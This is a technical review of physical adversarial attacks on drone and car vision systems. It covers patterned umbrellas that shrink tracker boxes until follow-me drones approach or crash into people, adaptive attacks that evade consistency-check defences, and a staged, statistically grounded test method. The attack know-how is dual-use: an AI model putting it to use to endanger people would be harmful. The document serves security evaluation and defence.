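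$$\dot d=-k\left(\frac{d}{\rho}-d_0\right).$$

The drone stops when $d=\rho\,d_0$. The gain affects how quickly it gets there but not where it stops. A more elaborate controller wouldn't remove the error either, because it would only bring the measured distance closer to its target, and that measurement is wrong.

With a gain of 0.5 per second, a starting distance of 12 m, and a box that is always 10% too short and 10% too narrow, the drone settles at 10.8 m, 1.2 m too close, and stays there as long as the error lasts. If the box lies inside the true one, their IoU is 0.81, so a detection test with a threshold of 0.5 would record no errors.

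Now suppose the box is half its proper size for three frames (a tenth of a second) and then correct. The IoU in those frames is 0.25, so the same test would record three failures. Yet the drone moves forward by less than 0.6 m, and once the boxes are correct again, it returns to within 10 cm of its proper distance in under four seconds.

In the worst case, the box shrinks relative to the person as the drone approaches. If the box stays at half its starting height in pixels however close the drone gets, the estimated distance stays at 24 m, so the controller keeps commanding 6 m/s forwards and the drone reaches the person in about two seconds.

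### Umbrella patterns on recorded video and at close range

*FlyTrap* tested whether a patterned umbrella could cause this kind of error. Its videos show four people filmed from the air on grass, in car parks, on bare ground and on a road. It used 23 videos to make the patterns and another 25, with 13,594 frames, to test them. For the open-loop test, software added the umbrella to the recorded footage. The trackers were MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older convolutional design, each with a different backbone.

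The attack counted as successful on a frame if the tracker's box lay entirely inside the umbrella, covered less than a set fraction of the umbrella's area, and had a confidence above a set level. The researchers varied both thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. The strongest patterns averaged 53.6%, ranging from 35.6% on the weakest combination to 78.7% on MixFormer. An umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%.

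The 53.6% comes from only six of the 25 videos, which show people and places the researchers had used to make the patterns. On the remaining videos, the score was 61.8% with new places, 56.6% with new people and 34.0% with both. Oddly, with familiar people, the attack did better in new places than in familiar ones. With six or seven videos in each group, differences of a few points probably mean little.

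The closed-loop measure is the final distance between the drone and the person. The researchers used three thresholds: 9 m, the range of a net gun; 6 m, the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras; and 0.5 m, which they counted as a crash.

*FlyTrap* reports 100% success in closed-loop tests in which the researchers had full knowledge of the tracker, but for safety an operator carried the drone instead of flying it. The operator moved it towards the umbrella until the shrunken box had grown back to its original size, where a real controller would stop. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m, in the same place and with the same person as in the training videos. The table compares the results with the open-loop scores. "Progressive" patterns were optimised to account for the drone's approach.

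| Tracker | Pattern | Open-loop score (%) | Within 9 m (%) | Within 6 m (%) | Within 0.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MixFormer | Ordinary | 42.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| MixFormer | Progressive | 78.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | Ordinary | 17.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | Ordinary | 44.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | Progressive | 50.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | Ordinary | 32.1 | 100 | 85.7 | 0 |

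The two measures differ so much because the open-loop score includes very strict thresholds, such as a box smaller than a tenth of the umbrella. An attack can fail most of these thresholds and still make the drone come much closer. The AlexNet pattern scored only 17.0% on recorded video, which would have made that system look fairly safe, but it brought the drone within 6 m every time.

The score also did not capture the most important difference between the patterns, which was how close they brought the drone. For the ResNet tracker, the ordinary and progressive patterns were only 6.5 points apart on recorded video, but the ordinary pattern never brought the drone within 0.5 m and the progressive one always did. In recordings of the printed umbrellas, the ordinary patterns shrank the box to about the same fraction at every distance, which by the formula above makes the drone stop partway.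 With the progressive patterns, the fraction fell as the camera came closer and picked up more detail. A patch that is weak from far away can therefore become stronger if its initial effect brings the drone nearer.

The 100% figures also need qualification. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them were already within 9 m before the attack began. Seven successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 65%.

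### Flights with commercial drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing which trackers the drones used. Only one of the printed patterns worked, an ordinary one made for MixFormer. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m from the person. It came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never crashed. The much smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 started at their preset distance of about 2 m and crashed in 60% and 80% of flights, respectively.

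With ten flights per drone, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The drones also can't be ranked from these results, because the Mini 4 Pro started six times further away than the other two.

The attack worked on these drones even though the patterns had transferred poorly between the open models. When the researchers tested patterns made for one tracker on the other three, the average open-loop score was 13.1% for ordinary patterns and 4.0% for progressive ones. The pattern that deceived the commercial drones had the highest transfer score, but that was only 18.2%. A low score on recorded video is therefore weak evidence that an attack won't affect an unknown system in flight. The other patterns failed, however, so an attack can't be assumed to transfer.

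A control test makes it unlikely that the umbrella worked just by hiding the person. The extended version of *FlyTrap* reports that none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. One of the patterns that failed had nearly the same distribution of colour values as the one that worked. These controls are better than those in many earlier patch studies.

### Consistency checks against an adaptive attack

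*FlyTrap* also tests three defences that look for inconsistencies over time. One of them, PercepGuard, classifies an object from the shape and movement of its boxes and raises an alarm if the result doesn't match the expected label. It raised an alarm in 0.7% of cases without an attack and in 60.7% with the ordinary attack. Against an adaptive version, the average alarm rate fell to 2.8%.

Avoiding PercepGuard lowered the attack's open-loop score on MixFormer only slightly, from 78.7% to 76.8%, and the score on the AlexNet tracker rose from 35.6% to 51.1%. A tester who used only the ordinary attack would have concluded that PercepGuard catches more than half of these attacks.

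The second defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with the output of an object detector and also checks the person's pose. Its average alarm rate was 88.8% for the ordinary attack and 52.4% for the adaptive one. These rates look much better than PercepGuard's, but a harmless umbrella also set off the alarm in 66.3% of cases. An operator who set the alarm threshold high enough to ignore harmless umbrellas would probably miss most adaptive attacks too.

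The third, VisionGuard, checks whether the drone's own motion looks normal. In simulation, it missed the attack at every threshold the researchers tried, including some that caused a false alarm during normal tracking. The evidence is limited because the test used one attacked sequence and one normal one, each about 13 seconds long. Still, the result is plausible, because a drone that flies smoothly towards an umbrella moves much like one that follows somebody walking away.

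### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Research on road vehicles, some of it by the same group, has produced the opposite result. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car drive past the stop line. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and removed detections of the sign to match those rates.

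The five attacks made the detectors miss the sign 45% of the time on average, and the most effective one did so 71.2% of the time. None of them caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks worked mostly at long range, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and under one of the attacks YOLOv3 still detected 90.4% of the altered signs between 15 and 20 m away, which was enough for the tracker to register the sign in time.

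The 71.2% overstates what the attack did. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, found no signs beyond 20 m, even unaltered ones. By the same calculation, it missed 66% of the unaltered signs. The attack therefore added only about 5 percentage points, so the lack of violations is less surprising than it sounds.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv2, the rate of missed signs rose from 71.2% to 87.8%, and the violation rate at 25 mph rose from 0% to 100%. As with the umbrellas, a modest change in the detector or tracker score was enough to make a system that had never failed fail every time.

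The original attacks also caused violations in some settings. At 35 mph, with gentler braking and different tracker settings, one of them caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of runs without any redesign. Its collision rate, averaged over the three detectors, rose from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. A faster car has to react from further away, where the attack worked better.

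The simulation may also have overstated how well the car copes with missed detections. The software removed detections at random, frame by frame, whereas a printed pattern tends to cause long runs of misses, which are harder for a tracker to bridge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although some attacks worked every time on a particular system.

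They trace much of this to memory. Once these systems detect a sign, they remember it until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it only has to succeed once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-p)^n.$$

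With $p=0.5$ and $n=10$, the attack hides a sign 0.1% of the time and creates a false one 99.9% of the time, because the memory makes missed signs less likely and false signs more likely.

This helps explain why the results for cars and drones differ. A car needs to detect a stop sign only once, in time to brake, so the rest of the system can make up for many misses. A follow-me drone needs the box to be the right size all the time. If the box is confidently and consistently too small, memory doesn't help, because every new measurement repeats the error. A drone that only had to notice a landing marker once would absorb errors much as the car does, and a car that uses box size to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead could be as exposed as the follow-me drone.

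### Other sensors and human operators

A second sensor can stop a wrong box from causing a crash if it measures distance directly. The Mini 4 Pro has obstacle sensors on all sides (DC Rainmaker review, 2023), while the Neo and the HoverAir X1 have none (DC Rainmaker, *DJI Neo vs The Gauntlet*, 2024). This matches the crash results, but the different starting distances could also explain them. *FlyTrap* suggests another possible cause, that the two small drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of the tracker.

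Obstacle sensors also act only when the drone is already close. They may stop it a metre or two from the umbrella, but the Mini 4 Pro still came within 9 m in six flights out of ten. To prevent that, the controller would have to compare the distance implied by the box with a measured distance throughout the flight. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, suggests requiring agreement from satellite positioning, motion sensors or depth sensors before the drone acts on camera data. Of these, only a depth sensor measures the distance to the person. The other two track the drone's own movement, which VisionGuard's failure suggests may not be enough. Wang and colleagues likewise expect checking a car's camera against its laser scanner to make attacks harder, but they don't consider it a fundamental defence.

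A human operator can correct only some errors. If the tracker loses the person, the operator can select them again, so an attack that only breaks tracking may lose a few seconds of footage. The operator has much less time to react when the drone approaches the person quickly. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro was moving forwards at 5 m/s and descending at 2.5 m/s, a combined speed of 5.6 m/s. If the operator took one second to react, the drone would cover nearly half of the 12 m starting distance, and any delay in the video would add to that. The Neo and the HoverAir X1 start only 2 m away and can follow someone without a controller or a phone, so there may be no operator watching.

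Driving research has found the same limit. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface caused a car with automated lane-centring to leave its lane before the driver could react. An operator is therefore a safeguard only if the error grows slowly enough for them to notice it and take over.

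## Evaluation methods that would close the gap

An operator may notice a wrong flight path too late, so testers have to find such failures beforehand. They could do this in four stages, from recorded video to real flights. Flying every model against every attack would cost too much, and testing only on stored photographs leaves out most of the imaging chain.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Main cost | Blind spot |
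|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of drone video | Recorded flights, camera data, patterns | AP, runs of misses, tracking errors | Recording and labelling | Delay and feedback |
| Replay on the onboard computer | The same video at normal speed | Streaming AP, delay, skipped frames | Setting up each computer | Feedback |
| Closed-loop simulation | 3D scenes, a flight model, the drone's software | Flight path, distance to people, lost targets | Building and checking the simulation | Differences between simulated and real images |
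| Flights | The aircraft and printed patterns | Real video and flight path | Staff, weather, safety measures | Few conditions and repetitions |

A system that fails a cheap test stage doesn't need an expensive one, unless the cheap stage gave the attacker an advantage that a real attacker would lack. A pass is less conclusive than a failure because every later stage adds new ways to fail.

### Replaying drone video

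The first stage uses recorded flights, and the attack must be added at the point where a real one would enter. For a printed sheet, that point comes before blur, noise and compression, whereas the VisDrone patch studies pasted patterns into finished frames. Software first uses the camera's position and angle to calculate where the sheet would appear in each frame. It then matches the sheet to the light, blurs it along the camera's path during the exposure, adds sensor noise and compresses the whole frame at the radio link's data rate. For an attack on decoded video, the software skips these steps and changes the decoded frames.

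The recording has to include the exposure time and the drone's motion data. It also needs a much higher data rate than the radio link allows, because otherwise the test compresses the scene twice and removes detail that the detector would have had in flight.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences, among the products of GARD, a research programme of the US defence research agency. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* explains that some of its scenes contain a green area into which the software inserts a newly computed pattern, so testers can attack each new defence without collecting new images. A drone team could do the same by laying a green sheet on a car roof and flying over it once. The sheet's edges would show the blur in each frame, and its brightness would show the light.

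Results in Armory's *Scenarios* illustrate why the test has to cover both compression and the type of attack. A classifier sorted overhead photographs into 45 kinds of scene. JPEG compression raised its accuracy from 6% to 40% against a faint perturbation spread over the image. Against a patch, accuracy was 23% without compression and 21% with it.

Armory found the same pattern in 100 short clips of human actions. Video compression raised accuracy from 0% to 81% against an attack that could change each colour value by about 1 level, but only to 23% when the limit was about 4 levels. Accuracy with compression was at most 1% against patches covering 10 to 20% of the picture. This agrees with the rounding calculation for H.264.

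The 40% on overhead photographs probably overstates the protection, because the testers had computed the perturbation on the classifier without compression.

### The same video on the drone's computer

In the second stage, the tester plays this video at normal speed into the drone's own computer. The computer runs the compressed version of the network that will be used in flight, alongside the rest of the flight software, and the tester calculates streaming accuracy from when the boxes become available. If the camera or the radio link adds delay in flight, the tester can delay each frame by the same amount. The computer should also run long enough to reach its normal flying temperature, with the airflow it would have on the aircraft.

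The test takes little time to run once the videos exist. If ten systems each process three versions of 20 videos, and each video lasts 20 seconds, the total is 3 hours and 20 minutes of video. The three versions can share one set of labels because the camera follows the same path in each.

If the manufacturer changes the video resolution or adds another program to the same processor, the old result may no longer hold. Repeating the replay after every software update would be an easy way to check.

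### Simulators and what they cover so far

A closed-loop simulation can show what happens after a wrong bounding box turns the drone, which recorded video can't. The simulator draws the camera's view, the drone's software finds the target and issues a command, and a flight model calculates the next camera position. The tester can let the simulated drone crash, which would be dangerous in a real flight with a person in front of the drone.

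The existing tools supply parts of this loop. The largest comparison of physical attacks among them is *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 23 attacks and 48 detectors in CARLA, a simulator for driving research. Each attack was rendered on three objects in ten kinds of weather, from eight directions, two elevations and five distances, at three locations, for a total of 7,200 images per attack. The whole benchmark has 8,256 evaluations.

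The main advantage of simulation is that it can repeat a scene and change only the pattern. On a real street, nobody can photograph two patterns in exactly the same light and from exactly the same position. Lian and colleagues also include objects with no added pattern and objects with random noise.

Lian and colleagues mainly measure recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. The researchers suggest that the stronger vehicle attacks account for an object's three-dimensional shape, while most attacks on people use flat patches. They also found that the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the most robust.

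Many newer detectors, including recent YOLO versions, resisted most of the attacks. Part of the reason may be that Lian and colleagues reused patterns that earlier researchers had optimised against older detectors. The benchmark includes no attacks designed for the newer detectors. It also uses single images, so it doesn't measure delay, tracking or flight.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms, as Armory's results from overhead views show. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives the following values for 20 simulated images under two attack methods.

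| Attack method | Defence | mAP, no attack | mAP, attacked | False objects per image, attacked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial Patch | None | 0.65 | 0.05 | 56.1 |
| Robust DPatch | None | 0.65 | 0.43 | 16.9 |
| Robust DPatch | JPEG compression | 0.59 | 0.40 | 9.0 |

Without an attack, the undefended detector reported 3.1 false objects per image, so Adversarial Patch raised the number about eighteenfold.

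On the same images, the detector kept two thirds of its mAP under Robust DPatch but almost none under Adversarial Patch, so a tester who used only Robust DPatch would have overestimated its robustness. JPEG compression reduced the drop from 0.22 to 0.19 but didn't improve performance, because the detector scored lower with the defense than without it, whether or not it was under attack.

Adding a depth camera helped more against Robust DPatch than against Adversarial Patch. With depth, Robust DPatch lowered mAP from 0.66 to 0.59, while Adversarial Patch still lowered it to 0.14. The samples are small, and the table has no random pattern as a control.

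Armory also tests video, using the same attack pattern in every frame, as if it were printed on a sheet. For a tracker that follows one pedestrian, Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* reports that the attack lowered mean IoU from 0.52 to 0.15 over 20 videos. Compressing the video raised the score under attack only to 0.17 and lowered the score on unattacked video to 0.45.

For trackers that follow several objects, Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives separate scores for finding objects and for keeping their identities. The stronger attack lowered the detection score from 0.49 to 0.18, but the identity score only from 0.62 to 0.57. The identity score covers only objects that the tracker found, so it can stay high even when the tracker misses most objects.

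These results are a few years old. According to a project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the original software is now only for GARD participants, and its developers direct everyone else to a newer library.

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that comes closer to a drone's imaging chain. It draws the adversarial pattern as part of the simulated scene, so the pattern receives the same shadows and reflections as its surroundings, whereas a pattern pasted in afterwards stayed bright on a shaded pavement. The tool can also move the camera in a straight line, rotate it or shake it.

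The failed defence in their example masked the background, assuming that it would stay still, and so removed a patch on a wall behind a pedestrian. When the camera moved slightly, the patch was no longer removed. The researchers illustrate this with a few frames and give no success rate, but a drone's camera is hardly ever still, so a test with a fixed camera could badly overstate how well such a defence works on a drone.

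The camera in this tool follows a preset path. *CARLA-GeAR*, from *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2022), likewise places a camera at chosen positions around a billboard or truck that carries a patch. Both tools create data for open-loop tests. To close the loop, a tester would have to add a model of the drone's flight and use the tracker's output to set the next camera position.

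### The simulator's own reality gap

One objection to testing in simulation is that it replaces one unrealistic test with another. Simulated roads and cars lack some of the detail of real ones, and a detector may behave differently on them for reasons unrelated to the attack.

The gap between simulated and real images may be larger in aerial views. *SkyScenes*, a collection of simulated aerial images, reports that for models trained on simulated images and used on real ones, recent methods have reduced the gap to as low as 20% in ground-level views, but it is up to 50% in aerial views. These figures don't include attacks, and a drone developer would do the reverse, testing a model trained on real images in a simulator. They are still a reason not to assume that a simulator validated for cars will work for drones.

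A simulator can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be outdoors. A detector that struggles with simulated cars may be easier to fool in the simulator than in real footage. If the simulator leaves out sensor noise or compression, a fine pattern may work there and fail in flight. A simulator that reproduces a pattern's colours badly could also make a dangerous pattern look harmless. Lian and colleagues found that many attacks did less damage in their benchmark than in the original papers. They attribute this to newer detectors and more demanding conditions, but the rendering could also contribute.

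Testers can measure the gap by repeating some real flights in the simulator, with the same route, light, camera settings and patterns. For each matched pair, they would compare the loss caused by the pattern:

$$g=\big(S_{\text{none}}-S_{\text{pattern}}\big)_{\text{simulated}}-\big(S_{\text{none}}-S_{\text{pattern}}\big)_{\text{real}},$$

where $S$ is the score and $g$ is the simulator's error in the effect of the attack. Subtracting the score without a pattern removes a constant difference in how difficult the images are. If $g$ is small for every height and pattern in the sample, the simulator can reasonably fill in the heights between them. If $g$ varies widely, even a small average doesn't make the simulator reliable.

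A simulator that is known to differ from real flight can still help find failures. If a pattern makes the simulated drone approach a person, the team can test that case outdoors. If no pattern does, the team still needs as many outdoor flights as before, because the simulator might not reproduce the effect.

### A score for delay and attack together

None of the scores used so far combines the worst attack with the effect of delay. The following one is a proposal that joins streaming accuracy to the search behind robust accuracy. Let $S_k(P)$ be a system's streaming score on flight $k$ with pattern $P$ in the scene, let $\varnothing$ mean no pattern, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of patterns that the budget allows. Over $K$ flights,

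$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k(\varnothing)\;-\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{B}}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k(P).$$

The minimum is outside the sum because an attacker who prints a sheet has to choose one pattern before the drone arrives and can't change it from frame to frame. Robust accuracy instead takes a separate minimum for every image. If the attacker could print a different sheet for each flight, the minimum would move inside the sum and the loss would be at least as large.

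Suppose a system scores 32 without a pattern, 27 with a random one and 12 with the most damaging pattern the testers found. It loses 20 points, 5 from the presence of a pattern and 15 from optimising it. Another system scores 16 without a pattern and 10 with its worst one. It loses only 6 points but does worse in both conditions, so a report should include the scores as well as the loss. As with robust accuracy, a better search for damaging patterns could reveal a larger loss.

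For a follow-me drone, AP matters less than whether the drone stays with the right person at a safe distance. $S_k$ could then be the share of the flight during which the tracker's latest box was close enough to the target's current position or, in closed-loop tests and flights, the share of time the drone was at a safe distance.

The formula means little without a physical budget. For a printed attack, that could be one matt A0 sheet lying flat on a car roof and a drone approaching from any direction at 30 to 120 m, with its camera up to 60 degrees from straight down. Anyone repeating the test would need these limits, the printer's colours and the drone's speed.

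The budget should also include the number of frames. In the example flight, the 2,160 rows of the image cover 43 m along the flight path, so a parked car stays in view for 2.9 seconds, or about 86 frames. A drone hovering for a minute would record the same sheet in 1,800 frames. For attacks that tamper with the video, the budget should specify how many frames the attacker may alter and how quickly.

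The search for $P$ has to be adaptive. The test attacker should know the detector, the defence, the codec and the resizing. Testers should first run the attack on the system without its defence. If the attack fails even there, its failure against the defended system can't be used to judge how well the defence works. Testers can then repeat the search with an attacker who knows less, since most real attackers won't have the full design.

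### Flights with controls

A real flight test needs to compare no sheet, a sheet with a random pattern and a sheet with the optimised pattern. The random pattern matters because a similar one caused most of the loss in Woo and Lee's digital roof test. It should match the optimised pattern in size, paper and range of colours, and its shapes should be about as coarse.

The team should test the three versions in quick succession, on the same route and in random order. If they always flew the optimised pattern last, fading light or a hot processor could look like an effect of the attack. Whoever labels the video and judges whether the drone lost its target shouldn't know which pattern was in use, though this is hard when the sheet is visible. Measuring the flight path automatically avoids this problem.

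Flights test whatever the earlier stages left out, including faults that nobody thought to simulate. But the team can fly only in the weather it gets and may have to stop a flight before a collision. If a dummy takes the place of a person, the team can let the drone come closer.

### Counting flights instead of frames

A drone records thousands of frames in a few minutes, which makes a small test look large, but the results in neighbouring frames are correlated. If each video has $m$ frames and the results within a video have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ frames carry about as much information as

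$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Du and colleagues' street footage has 5,225 frames. If it came in videos of 600 frames with an assumed correlation of 0.5, it would be worth about 17 independent frames. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error would then be about 12 percentage points, not the 0.7 points that the raw number of frames suggests.

Longer videos hardly help. If the frames within a video have a correlation of 0.5, the video gives no more information than two independent frames, however long it runs. The actual correlation depends on the flight, and testers can estimate it from their own data.

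It is simpler to give each flight one score and treat the flight as the unit of analysis. For each group of three flights, the tester subtracts the score with the optimised pattern from the score with the random one, then averages the differences across groups. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, ten groups give a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 points and 40 groups give about ±5.

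Measuring the rate of rare failures takes many more flights. *FlyTrap*'s ten flights with the DJI Mini 4 Pro ended without a crash, which is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 flights with no crash, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. To show that it is below 1%, they would need 299. Flying all three versions 59 times would take 177 flights, or about 30 hours at ten minutes each.

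Even whole flights may not be independent. Fifty passes over the same white car on one afternoon measure robustness precisely, but only for that car in that light. Five passes over each of ten cars, spread over several days, would give a better estimate for cars that weren't tested.

### An experiment to measure transfer

A team can directly measure how well still-image robustness predicts robustness in flight by testing the same models and defences on static images and then at each of the four stages. The static test should include both the usual per-pixel attack and a pasted patch. Otherwise, both the medium and the attack would change between the static test and flight, and the comparison could not separate their effects.

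Evaluators should test each model at each stage with the unchanged pattern from the static test and with a pattern re-optimised for that stage. The unchanged pattern shows whether the attack's effect carries over, and the re-optimised pattern shows how vulnerable the system is at that stage. If the unchanged pattern fails in flight but the re-optimised one succeeds, the static attack didn't transfer, but the drone still isn't robust.

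*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) broke the move from digital to physical attacks into steps and measured where the differences came from. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu and colleagues used a regression to predict whether an attack would succeed. The choice of detector mattered most, followed by whether the attack was digital or physical, then the object's size in the picture. A transfer experiment should therefore separately vary the detector, whether the attack is digital or physical, and the drone's height, which affects the object's size.

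*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) tested 20 detectors, enough for such an experiment, on aerial images with physical patches, and it calls for work to connect digital and physical tests. For a patch made for the SSD detector, the rank correlation between the detectors' scores without and with the patch is about 0.78, so clean performance was a fairly good guide to performance with that patch. But one patch made for one detector is a mild test of the other 19, and the detection scores don't cover processing delay or a drone's flight.

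For the full experiment, the team would compare scores directly wherever the measure stays the same. AP on static images and AP on replayed video give a meaningful difference in points. AP and the final distance to a person don't, so there the comparison has to use ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in two tests of $n$ models without ties, the Spearman rank correlation is

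$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With ten models, $\rho$ must reach about 0.65 to differ from zero at the 5% level. A result of 0.65 would still be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.03 to 0.91. It would show that the static ranking carries some information, but not that a buyer can rely on it. With 20 models, the threshold falls to about 0.45.

*FlyTrap* tested four trackers in both open and closed loop, but four are too few to establish whether rankings transfer. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

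Measurement error in the flight scores also makes transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose the static scores are exact, but half of the variance in flight scores between models is measurement error. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the measured one would be only about 0.71. The team can check for this by splitting each model's flights in half and comparing the model rankings from the two halves.

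A high correlation across all models can also hide differences between the static and in-flight rankings of the best ones. Reporting how often the model with the higher static score also did better in flight would help someone choosing between two models. With ten models, the team could calculate this share over all 45 pairs, and separately for pairs with similar static scores.

At every stage, the team would measure how much each defence improves accuracy under attack and how much it reduces accuracy without one. A defence that gains 15 points on static images and 12 on replayed video, but only 2 on the onboard computer, has probably lost most of its benefit to delay or to compression of the neural network. Testing at every stage would show where the loss occurs, which comparing only photographs and flights could not.

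Testing ten systems with 20 groups of three flights each would take 600 flights, or 100 hours at ten minutes per flight, and twice as many if the team also tested a defence on every system. The team could fly less by filming printed patterns in real flights and running all ten systems on that footage. Only the tests of how the drone steers would then need separate flights, and the team could fly three or four systems to check the simulator's results for the rest.

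### How far aviation guidance has moved

Regulators are developing rules that would require developers to state the conditions in which a system works and support that claim with evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that older software standards fall short because they rely on engineers writing down what the software must do, whereas a trained network's behaviour comes largely from its data.

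In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions for which the developer says it is suitable (EASA, 2026). EASA suggests asking where the limits of that domain lie and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. Its approach also includes robustness testing and checks that the data are representative.

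For a drone's camera system, the domain could specify the heights, speeds, camera angles, light and weather, much as a physical budget does. But testing evenly across the domain isn't enough when someone is trying to cause a failure. A pattern that works only between 65 and 75 m would barely lower an average score over 30 to 120 m, while an attacker who knew the drone's usual height could use it on every flight. The paper mentions cyber threats but doesn't set a budget for printed patterns, require adaptive attacks or specify how many test flights to run.

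Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published detailed specifications for consultation in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Many small camera drones will be outside the strictest rules anyway, because aircraft in the EU's low-risk "open" category don't need certification.

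The industry standard is also late. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing a document on machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the document in June 2026.

In late 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee had planned to release the accompanying report on use cases in spring 2026, but the target is now mid-2027. A separate report on information security for AI in aviation, which is more likely to include guidance on deliberate attacks, is also a draft due at the end of 2026.
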